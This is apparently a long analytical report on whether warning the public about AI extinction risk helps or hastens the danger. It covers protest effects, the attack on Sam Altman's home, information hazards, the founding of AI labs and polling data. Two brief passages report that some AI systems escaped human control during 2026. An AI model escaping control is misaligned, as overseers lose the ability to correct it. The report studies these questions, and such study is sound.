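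There have been some signs of change since then. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes the London march as an early coalition. Its reporter asked marchers about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, that week's biggest AI story, and found that they had not been following it, so the organisers had reached beyond the usual audience. Senator Sanders is better evidence for McCoy's view, because he both celebrates local votes against data centres and wants to ban superintelligence. But no legislature has yet passed such a ban, and Leicht expects concern about extinction risk to drop out during bargaining over a bill.

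### Protest and its effect on moderates

The idea of a radical flank effect came from the sociologist Herbert Haines's study of donations to seven major American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, which Waging Nonviolence (2022) recounts. He found that white donors gave more to moderate Black organisations as others became more radical, although many people would have expected a backlash.

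Social Change Lab looked for the same effect among the British public in November 2022, when members of Just Stop Oil spent a week stopping traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries over it. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth.

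Most of that rise probably had another cause. The researchers scored awareness and support on numerical scales and estimated that each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness had risen by 0.21 points, from 2.71 to 2.92, so on the same scales:

**rise linked to the protests = 0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points**

Average support actually rose by 0.06 points, from 4.35 to 4.41, which leaves about two-thirds of the increase unexplained. The United Nations climate conference COP27, held during the same fortnight, may account for much of it. Even the remaining third is uncertain, because people who follow the news closely would have heard more about both the blockade and the conference. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil did not correlate with support for climate policies, as it should have if general climate news were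 responsible.

That reply contains bad news for anyone who wants a law. People who became more aware of the protesters were, if anything, slightly less supportive of climate policies, though the difference could be due to chance. There were also weak signs of polarisation, as people who already disliked moderate environmentalists turned further against climate policy.

The experimental evidence is less favourable. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, actions such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure lowered support for the activists and for measures such as a carbon tax, and did not increase support for a more moderate group. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), two later studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, found that extreme tactics turned people against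 the activists but not against the cause. These experiments measured reactions to a short description, whereas a real campaign lasts for months.

In 2021 members of Insulate Britain blocked motorways to demand that the government insulate all social housing by 2025 and plan to insulate all other homes. After three weeks, 72% of the public opposed the protests, according to a YouGov poll cited by InfluenceWatch. Academics at the University of Bristol argued at the time, in *Insulate Britain*, that an unpopular blockade could still work because disruption, particularly when it is new, brings press coverage.

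Insulate Britain announced in February 2022 that it had failed. By November the Labour Party had made insulation a central policy and the Conservative government had announced a £1 billion scheme. Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* gives the group the credit, but the fund pays for such protests. Rogers claims more modestly that the protests drew attention to insulation and that moderate groups then made progress.

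Russia's invasion of Ukraine is another possible explanation. It began in the same month that the group gave up, and it made gas bills a national crisis, which gave ministers a strong reason to insulate homes regardless of the protests. The £1 billion scheme was also small compared with what the protesters demanded, at about £34 for each of Britain's 29 million homes. The protesters may have helped to make the policy feasible by the time the crisis made it attractive, but the sequence of events doesn't prove it.

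AI campaigners should expect less help from radicals than climate campaigners got, because AI safety has no moderate group nearly as well known as Friends of the Earth.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

The attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive on 10 April 2026 raises the hardest objection to warning the public about extinction. According to court filings described in AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), the accused man, a 20-year-old from Texas, had warned in his writings of "impending extinction". The authorities say he set fire to a gate and, less than an hour later, threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters.

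Prosecutors say he had also written a document urging others to target technology leaders, as KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held* reports. Nobody was hurt. He pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis and had publicly advocated peaceful measures. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

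The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Their objection has force even if no campaigner ever encouraged an attack, because a desperate listener who hears that a few well-known executives may soon kill everyone can conclude that he should stop them by any means. If, for illustration, one listener in ten million reasons this way, a warning that reaches 10,000 enthusiasts will almost certainly miss him, but one that reaches 300 million people will reach about thirty such people.

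PauseAI, in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), replied that the man had no role in the group and had attended none of its events, and that its moderators had once warned him about an ambiguous message. It mainly argues that frightened people look for something to do, and that without an organised peaceful movement they would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Transformer adds that decades of dire warnings about the climate have not led to comparable violence against oil executives.

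Neither reply is conclusive. If the charges are true, two years in PauseAI's online forum did not restrain him, though a chat forum offers much less company and supervision than a local group that meets in person. The climate comparison is imperfect because climate change is gradual and has thousands of contributors, while people who warn about AI often name a handful of people and a deadline a few years away.

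Silence from campaigners would not remove the danger of violence, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky published their arguments years ago and anyone can find them. Hostility to AI executives also does not depend on a fear of extinction, since many of the people who cheered the attack online had no connection with AI safety. Campaigners do control how they describe their opponents and what they ask frightened people to do. Some have said explicitly that violence would also fail to achieve its aims. The commentator thezvi writes in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that nothing hurts a cause more.

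### British abolition

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that British abolition should give campaigners hope. The slave trade was deeply embedded in the economy and very costly to give up, but abolitionists changed the public's mind quickly. They also worked to persuade Parliament and the public at the same time, so their record shows what each effort contributed.

The Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade formed in 1787. Thomas Clarkson collected evidence from sailors and ports, Olaudah Equiano published an account of his own enslavement, and William Wilberforce argued the case in the House of Commons. In 1791 the Commons rejected his bill by 163 votes to 88. The campaigners then organised 519 petitions with roughly 390,000 signatures, and many households stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. In April 1792 the Commons voted by 230 to 85 to abolish the trade gradually.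 Few campaigns show the effect of public pressure so clearly, because the same House had voted the other way a year earlier on much the same evidence.

The British slave trade still continued for another fifteen years. The House of Lords delayed abolition, and from 1793 war with revolutionary France made mass petitioning look dangerous. The next advance came from insiders. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen helped design a law that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Its supporters presented it as a way to weaken France, and it removed a large part of the trade without much public argument. Parliament banned the rest in 1807, by 283 votes to 16 in the Commons.

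Ending slavery itself took both methods again. The Act of 1833 followed a rebellion by enslaved people in Jamaica, an expansion of the right to vote and more than 5,000 new petitions. Parliament also bought off the commercial opposition by paying slave owners £20 million. The people they had enslaved received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners until 1838.

The campaigners against the British slave trade needed five years to win a vote in the Commons, twenty to ban the trade and fifty-one to free the people it had enslaved. After they lost in 1791, they could try again, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. People who expect superintelligence within a few years, and who think nobody could control it once it exists, do not believe they would get a second attempt.

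## The case that raising awareness can hasten the danger

A campaign to raise awareness can increase the danger even if it wins no laws, because warning people that a technology could be decisive also gives them a reason to build it. Those able to act on that reason are mostly elites, such as a billionaire who can found a company or a defence minister who can fund a programme.

A warning about superintelligence can attract or deter a government minister, depending on how much of it he believes. Suppose he values a superintelligence under his control at +100, one that escapes control at −100, and not building one at 0. If he thinks his scientists have a 90% chance of keeping control, the project is worth 80 to him (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100). If he thinks the chance is 40%, it is worth −20 and he should not build it. Campaigners want him to accept both that the technology is powerful and that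 nobody can control it, but he has an incentive to believe the first claim and doubt the second. Even if he accepts both, he may go ahead because he expects a rival to build the system anyway, in which case holding back would not protect him.

### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls this kind of harm an attention hazard. Merely drawing attention to an especially potent idea or fact raises the risk, even if the idea is already "known" and the warning contains no blueprint. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and limited time to investigate them, so defenders who publicly discuss their worst vulnerability do part of his research for him.

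The best-documented case comes from al-Qaeda. In late 2001 a Wall Street Journal reporter in Kabul bought computers that the seller said had come from the office of Muhammad Atif, the group's military chief. The newspaper said American officials had confirmed that the files were authentic, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*. The files included a message to Atif dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, another al-Qaeda leader, which the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes. Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading about biological weapons, wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed them only because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing alarm about how easy they were to make. The two men started a programme the next month.

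He did not name the enemy who had alerted him. The article suggests it was William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to show how small an amount of anthrax could devastate Washington. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, said instead that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Aum Shinrikyo cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both accounts may be partly true. Osama bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998, so the group already wanted them, and the alarm in the West helped it decide which kind to pursue.

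The programme failed. Al-Qaeda gave it an initial budget of a few thousand dollars, never recruited the scientists it needed, and abandoned its laboratory when the American-led coalition invaded Afghanistan in October 2001. The warnings had encouraged an attempt, but no attack followed. Officials who stressed how easy these weapons were to make had also made them sound more attractive than they were.

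When states show alarm about a technology, even by signing a treaty against it, their enemies may conclude that it is useful. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, cite the Geneva Protocol of 1925, in which governments publicly renounced biological weapons. Japan concluded that the Western powers thought the weapons useful, and it developed and used them in the Second World War.

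Silence also has risks. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who discovers the secrecy infers that the idea is valuable. He also hoped that studying existential risks would, on balance, reduce them, though he described this as something one likes to believe, not as a finding.

### Landau-Taylor's argument

Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in Palladium Magazine, that people who warn about superintelligence have already brought about what they feared. His first example is DeepMind, the oldest of the current leading AI companies. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute (now MIRI) and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the cause, also invested early.

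He says OpenAI's founders got the idea that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful from Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy then directed $30 million to the company in 2017. Anthropic began in 2021, when a group left OpenAI, citing safety. It soon received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was effective altruism's second-largest donor until his arrest for fraud. From 2015, the effective altruism movement also invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at its conferences.

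Landau-Taylor adds that the movement's leaders knew of this danger. In 2013 he asked two of them, including the head of MIRI, why raising awareness would not just inspire people to build AI faster. Both called that outcome entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh it.

He expects governments to react as the entrepreneurs did. If campaigners persuade the US government that AI is too important to leave to private companies, he predicts that the government will develop it for military purposes, as he says it has done with every powerful technology of the past hundred years. The same researchers would then do the same work for military laboratories. He would prefer to improve universities, companies and the civil service so that they cope better with whatever arrives.

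He also denies that delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse. This argument is weaker, because many people who want a slowdown want the time for technical research, which accumulates whoever is in office. But a reader can reject his argument about delay and still accept that warnings attract people who want to build the technology.

### What the founders wrote

Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a message that Sam Altman sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, about half a year before they announced OpenAI. Altman had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded "almost definitely not". Because he expected others to develop it regardless, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose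 technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

Fear of DeepMind continued after OpenAI's launch. In the *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, made up of emails from Musk's lawsuit against the company, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman saying that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers" to kill the new company.

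The founders soon suspected one another as well. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes a 2017 email warning Musk that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk left the next year and later founded another competitor, xAI. People who think AGI could give its owner control of the world have a strong reason not to trust anyone else with it, so the belief tends to increase the number of companies trying to build it.

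The warnings also affected how the founders meant to run OpenAI. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI chose which emails to publish during its dispute with Musk, so they are not a neutral sample, but this one shows that safety was part of the plan from the start.

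In a February 2023 post reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman knew first-hand how OpenAI was started, but he was also answering a man who had publicly attacked his work, and may have enjoyed giving him the credit.

The evidence that the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico led to OpenAI is weaker. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, held the conference that January. Landau-Taylor treats it as the more immediate inspiration for OpenAI, because Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there and co-founded OpenAI months later. But Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014, and in his May email Altman gave Google as the reason to act. The conference may have brought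 the future founders closer together without giving them the idea.

Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, confirms that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. She also describes him as initially wanting to speed up the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence would transform the world. Some of the early publicity therefore promoted AI, and it would be unfair to blame all of its effects on warnings.

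Anthropic's founding supports only a narrower version of the claim that raising awareness can hasten the danger. Its founders were already building frontier AI at OpenAI, so their fears better explain why they left than why they worked on AI at all. Their departure created another well-funded competitor, which might have sped up the others.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The first reply to Landau-Taylor is that warnings changed which companies built the technology, but not the technology itself. Faster chips and larger datasets were making neural networks (the kind of software behind modern AI) more useful regardless of warnings about extinction. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. By 2021 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it kept from the public until after OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022. That history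 suggests that the capability would have arrived anyway, but that a rival hastened its release. Even a small acceleration matters to anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

A second reply is that the same warnings created the field of AI safety. After the Puerto Rico conference Musk gave $10 million for safety research, and Landau-Taylor himself accepts that the arguments about superintelligence are strong enough to justify technical work. A rough calculation shows what the trade requires:

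**growth in safety research needed to break even = years without the warnings ÷ years with them**

If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived in 20 years and the warnings brought it forward to 15, the safety field has to be a third larger (20 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.33) to do the same amount of work. The field hardly existed before the warnings, so it has easily grown by more than that. But this calculation assumes that more researchers can make up for less time, and some problems may take time however many people work on them. A company in a race may also not wait for the results.

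The third reply is that spreading an idea becomes less hazardous once every actor capable of using it already knows it. Lewis and colleagues argue similarly that sharing a risky idea in biology is safer when the potential misusers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it or will soon discover it. Only a few companies and states can afford to build frontier AI, and by now their leaders have heard that it could be decisive. The reply was much weaker in 2010, when the idea of superintelligence had been in print for decades but few people with money took it seriously. Yudkowsky offered Thiel a reason to do so.

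Records from companies with no link to the safety movement would help to separate these explanations. If the budgets and plans of Google's other AI teams, Facebook and Baidu before 2015 already pointed to today's systems arriving at about the same time, the warnings did little harm. If those budgets and plans grew only after OpenAI appeared, Landau-Taylor has a better case.

Campaigners could test how awareness affects governments by running an experiment like the one with the Brazilian mayors. They could brief a random half of a group of lawmakers about extinction risk, then compare how the two halves vote on safety rules and military AI. ControlAI's count of signatures can't show this effect, because a lawmaker can sign a warning about superintelligence and also vote to build it before China does.

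### Did governments race?

Landau-Taylor published his prediction on 31 January 2025, and much of what the American government did that year fits it. In February Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. In July the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In November President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

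China talked more about cooperation but pursued the technology just as openly. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. The next month his government published a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030.

These events support the prediction better than they support Landau-Taylor's explanation for it. Vance was dismissing the people who warn about AI, and the American plan was mainly about competition with China. ChatGPT's success and the progress of Chinese companies would have given both governments reason to compete even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Landau-Taylor could answer that officials accepted the claim about power but discarded the claim about control, as the minister in the example might. He would need evidence that the warnings influenced the decisions to show this.

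Landau-Taylor's stronger claim, that the government would take over the research, had not come true by late 2026. Private companies still train the leading models, and Anthropic itself decided in November to delay its next one. Senior American officials also did not respond to Anthropic's Mythos model only by seeking an advantage, since the Treasury got involved because banks were alarmed. Landau-Taylor says he was wrong about this once before. In 2013 he and others expected a race between countries, but the race turned out to be between American companies.

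### Which audience carries more of the risk

For AI, the argument is stronger against informing elites than against informing the public. Thiel, Musk and Altman had the money or connections to turn an alarming idea into a company within months. The greatest danger comes from informing people who have such resources but have not yet taken AI seriously, such as a military leader in a country with no large AI programme.

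Transformer reports that safety advocates long avoided public attention, partly because they feared sparking a race. That caution looks misdirected, since they were discussing the subject with the researchers and investors who, unlike the public, could have started one.

A public campaign has the same problem, because elites hear it too. Cohen was speaking to American television viewers, and al-Zawahiri learned about biological weapons from Western publications. A speaker in a private meeting can at least choose the listener and correct misunderstandings. Voters can also add to a race by electing a candidate who promises to build the technology first.

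The balance is different for engineered diseases. There, Lewis and colleagues worry about the many unsophisticated people who would never find the dangerous idea on their own, and a television broadcast reaches far more of them than a briefing for health officials.

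## What the public knows about AI risk, and what informing people changes

The basic warning about AI helps only people who have not heard it, and lack of awareness no longer seems to be the main obstacle in the United States. Most Americans say they are worried when pollsters ask, and about a third call the danger high, but they take several other harms from AI more seriously.

### What people name without a prompt

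An open question is a strict test of awareness because it doesn't suggest any answers. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to name the three most likely causes of human extinction. It counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026.

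With only 300 people in a sample, chance alone can move these figures by several points:

**margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ people surveyed)**

The margin of error for the latest round is about 5 points either way. Between two samples of 300, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 points at these levels, so the ten-point rise during 2026 is probably real, but the three-point rise between 2023 and 2024 could easily be noise. The Observatory trusts the trend more than the 34% figure, which it says means little on its own, partly because some participants don't take the questions seriously. It suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue systems caused the latest rise.

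The formula does not correct for who takes part. The Existential Risk Observatory recruits through the online platform Prolific, and a commenter on one of its earlier studies warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, with 74% having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. That skew matters more now than it did in 2022. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A panel with too many liberals would therefore show a steeper rise than the country as a whole.

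Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a similar open question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 9% would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events were at 25%.

When YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes in 2023, 17% picked AI or robots, nearly twice the share who gave that answer to an open question. Only 38% picked climate change, a smaller share than in the open question. Rethink Priorities explains that people chose about two items from YouGov's list but nearly always wrote down three answers of their own, which should make every figure from the list lower. It offers two guesses about why AI's figure was higher. Some people may find the idea plausible only once somebody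 suggests it, while others may have thought of it already but feared that it would look silly. An open question would miss the second group, although they would be aware of the risk.

### What people say when a pollster raises the subject

Figures are much higher when pollsters name the danger themselves, but their questions differ a great deal. The table compares the Quinnipiac University Poll with a Politico survey that Common Dreams reported and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. It also includes two polls from November 2026: one of 1,006 Germans for the industry association Bitkom, covered in etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026), and one of 1,800 Russians, covered in Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026).

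| Poll, 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, US, September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Politico, US, September | Risk that AI could wipe out human society | 63% said moderate to certain | Common Dreams |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, US, October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% said high | The Pulse of NH |
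| Bitkom, Germany, November | Fear that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity | 49% shared it | etailment |
| Russian Field, Russia, November | Whether fears of AI escaping human control are justified or exaggerated | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated | Komsomolskaya Pravda |

The 73% in September and the 33% in October are compatible, because the two pollsters asked Americans different questions. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of ending humanity can honestly tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, since its question is only about what AI "could potentially" do, but she would not tell ABC's pollsters that the risk is high. Campaigners who quote only the 73% make the public sound more alarmed than it is.

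There is less reason to think that ordinary people are less convinced than specialists. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5%, even though the question also covered severe and permanent disempowerment, which should have made the answers higher. Many members of the public had probably never thought about the number before, so they may have meant only that extinction is possible, but their answers don't support the idea that the public finds the claim absurd.

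Fear of AI also coexists with hope. Bitkom found that 56% of Germans see AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. Since 49% fear that it could wipe out humanity, at least 5% must hold both views (49 + 56 − 100), and the real overlap is probably much larger. Older people were the most afraid in both Germany and Russia. In Germany, 61% of those aged 65 and over feared extinction, compared with 34% of those under 30. But in an AP-NORC poll of Americans, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than people over 60.

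The American polls partly support the insiders' fear of polarisation. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans called the risk of extinction high. YouGov's figures suggest that the gap opened because liberals became more worried while conservatives' concern hardly changed. During this period, President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax. Democrats and Republicans agree more about what government should do. About eight in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

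Support for a halt depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. Politico found that 48% of Americans favoured pausing the development of more advanced models, compared with 31% who wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Many people who support a pause when the only alternative is to continue would apparently accept a slowdown instead.

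### Where extinction ranks among other worries

Americans rate the risk of extinction well below other risks from AI. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, while 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. When Quinnipiac asked which of two sources of harm to humanity worried people more, 52% chose other people misusing AI and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Germans ranked these risks similarly, with 80% seeing AI in the wrong hands as a danger to humanity.

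People worry less about losing their own jobs to technology than campaigners sometimes assume. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. That is far below the 65% who see a high risk of widespread job losses, so most people who expect AI to eliminate jobs seem to have other people's jobs in mind.

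Questions that let people express concern about everything hide the differences between how they view extinction and nearer harms. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues used, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, close to the roughly 60% concerned about losing control of it. Among parents, 52% worried that their child would form a friendship with an AI, and 69% worried about a romantic relationship. The differences become clear when a pollster makes people choose or sets a higher bar, such as "high risk".

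How important AI is to the public overall is less certain. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that AI harming politics ranked third, at 51.9%, and AI harming the economy seventh in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears in April 2026. Chapman had not asked specifically about AI before, so AI's first appearance in the top ten does not show that fear of it rose. People can also fear something without voting on it. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were American voters' top priorities in October.

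Climate change came last of the 11 issues in that survey. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*, 29% of voters called it extremely important, compared with 50% for the economy. Yet in 2024, Britons named climate change more often than any other cause of extinction. The countries and years differ, but the contrast suggests that AI might still come last among voters' concerns even if everyone could name it as an extinction risk.

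No survey has asked a large national sample whether they have heard the claim that AI could cause extinction, so estimates of how many people are unaware, unpersuaded or occupied with other things are rough. The 25% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were not so concerned or not concerned at all seem unpersuaded. Awareness must be higher than the 34% who named AI unprompted, since an open question misses some people who know the claim. The largest group accepts that there is some danger but worries more about something else. In Britain in 2024, when 9% named AI, unawareness may still have mattered more.

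### What happens when people get the warning

In three experiments in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about AI catastrophe did not make people care less about the harms AI already causes. They designed the experiments to test a long-standing complaint from critics of the extinction warning, who say it distracts people from those harms. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants saw headlines about catastrophe, others read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. Campaigners can therefore warn about extinction without making people indifferent to biased software or lost jobs, at least in the short run.

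The Observatory measured how much ordinary news coverage changes people's estimates of extinction risk. It recruited ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands, asked them about the causes and likelihood of human extinction, showed them an article or a video, and then asked again. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About 40% of participants named AI as a cause for the first time or ranked it higher than before, and that share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

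Those figures probably overstate the effect. Every participant saw a warning, so there was no control group. People who answer the same question before and after a frightening video can also guess what the researchers hope to find. The Observatory did not check how long the change lasted, but it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

It found that participants who had become more aware of the danger were no more supportive of military involvement in AI, and many wanted government regulation. For those who fear that warnings start arms races, this is reassuring about citizens, but it isn't evidence about how military leaders would react.

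A longer and more expensive kind of persuasion had a similar average effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could continue largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

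| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people out of ten changing their minds, which could easily be chance. The pattern among the other 78 is more reliable, and a simple explanation is that people who already knew the argument had little to learn from hearing it again. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the people who knew least tended to end the evening most alarmed. Confidence also rose most among those with little prior familiarity. Believers in the fidelity argument might see this as a warning that an hour's exposure produces more conviction than understanding.

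This audience was far from typical, since its members had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both questionnaires. The speaker helped write the study, and the second questionnaire came immediately after the talk, so it didn't measure what anyone believed a month later.

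Still, the difference between newcomers and experts may matter more to campaigners than that between the public and elites. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between academics and everyone else. A minister who has never heard the argument is as much a newcomer as a bookshop customer. One more briefing is unlikely to change the mind of a laboratory director who has heard the argument for ten years.

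### Which warning makes people willing to act

Convincing people that AI is more dangerous than they thought is not enough to make them write to a politician. So Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages Americans thought most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

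They used maximum difference scaling, a method that forces people to choose. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question displayed four messages picked at random. The person selected the most compelling and the least compelling. With 60 messages on display in total (15 × 4), she saw each one about three times. A simple score of this kind is:

**score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown**

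A message that people choose as best and worst equally often scores zero. Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from message to message. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. This agrees with the British trial in which messages about extinction mobilised people least.

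Trippenbach and colleagues explain this by arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives. They also point to internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction and rose in late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

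The message test did not measure any of these mechanisms. A more important limitation for campaigners is that forced choices show only relative appeal, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. Nobody in the test signed a petition. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom saw them as a political issue, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. The most compelling theme may therefore not produce the most letters. Trippenbach also works for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues for the kind of public mobilisation that its results support.

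Some of the paper's evidence is out of date. In November 2025 it reported no strong evidence that concern about existential risks was growing, but YouGov's figures for liberals and the Observatory's latest round now suggest growth, at least in the United States. A message about systems escaping control might also be more effective now, because some systems did escape in the past year and the danger has become less abstract, but nobody has repeated the test.

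### What elites want compared with everyone else

If elites and the public wanted the same things from AI policy, the choice of which to inform would depend mainly on cost. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best comparison so far of what the two groups want. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and showed them pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The survey combined these features at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

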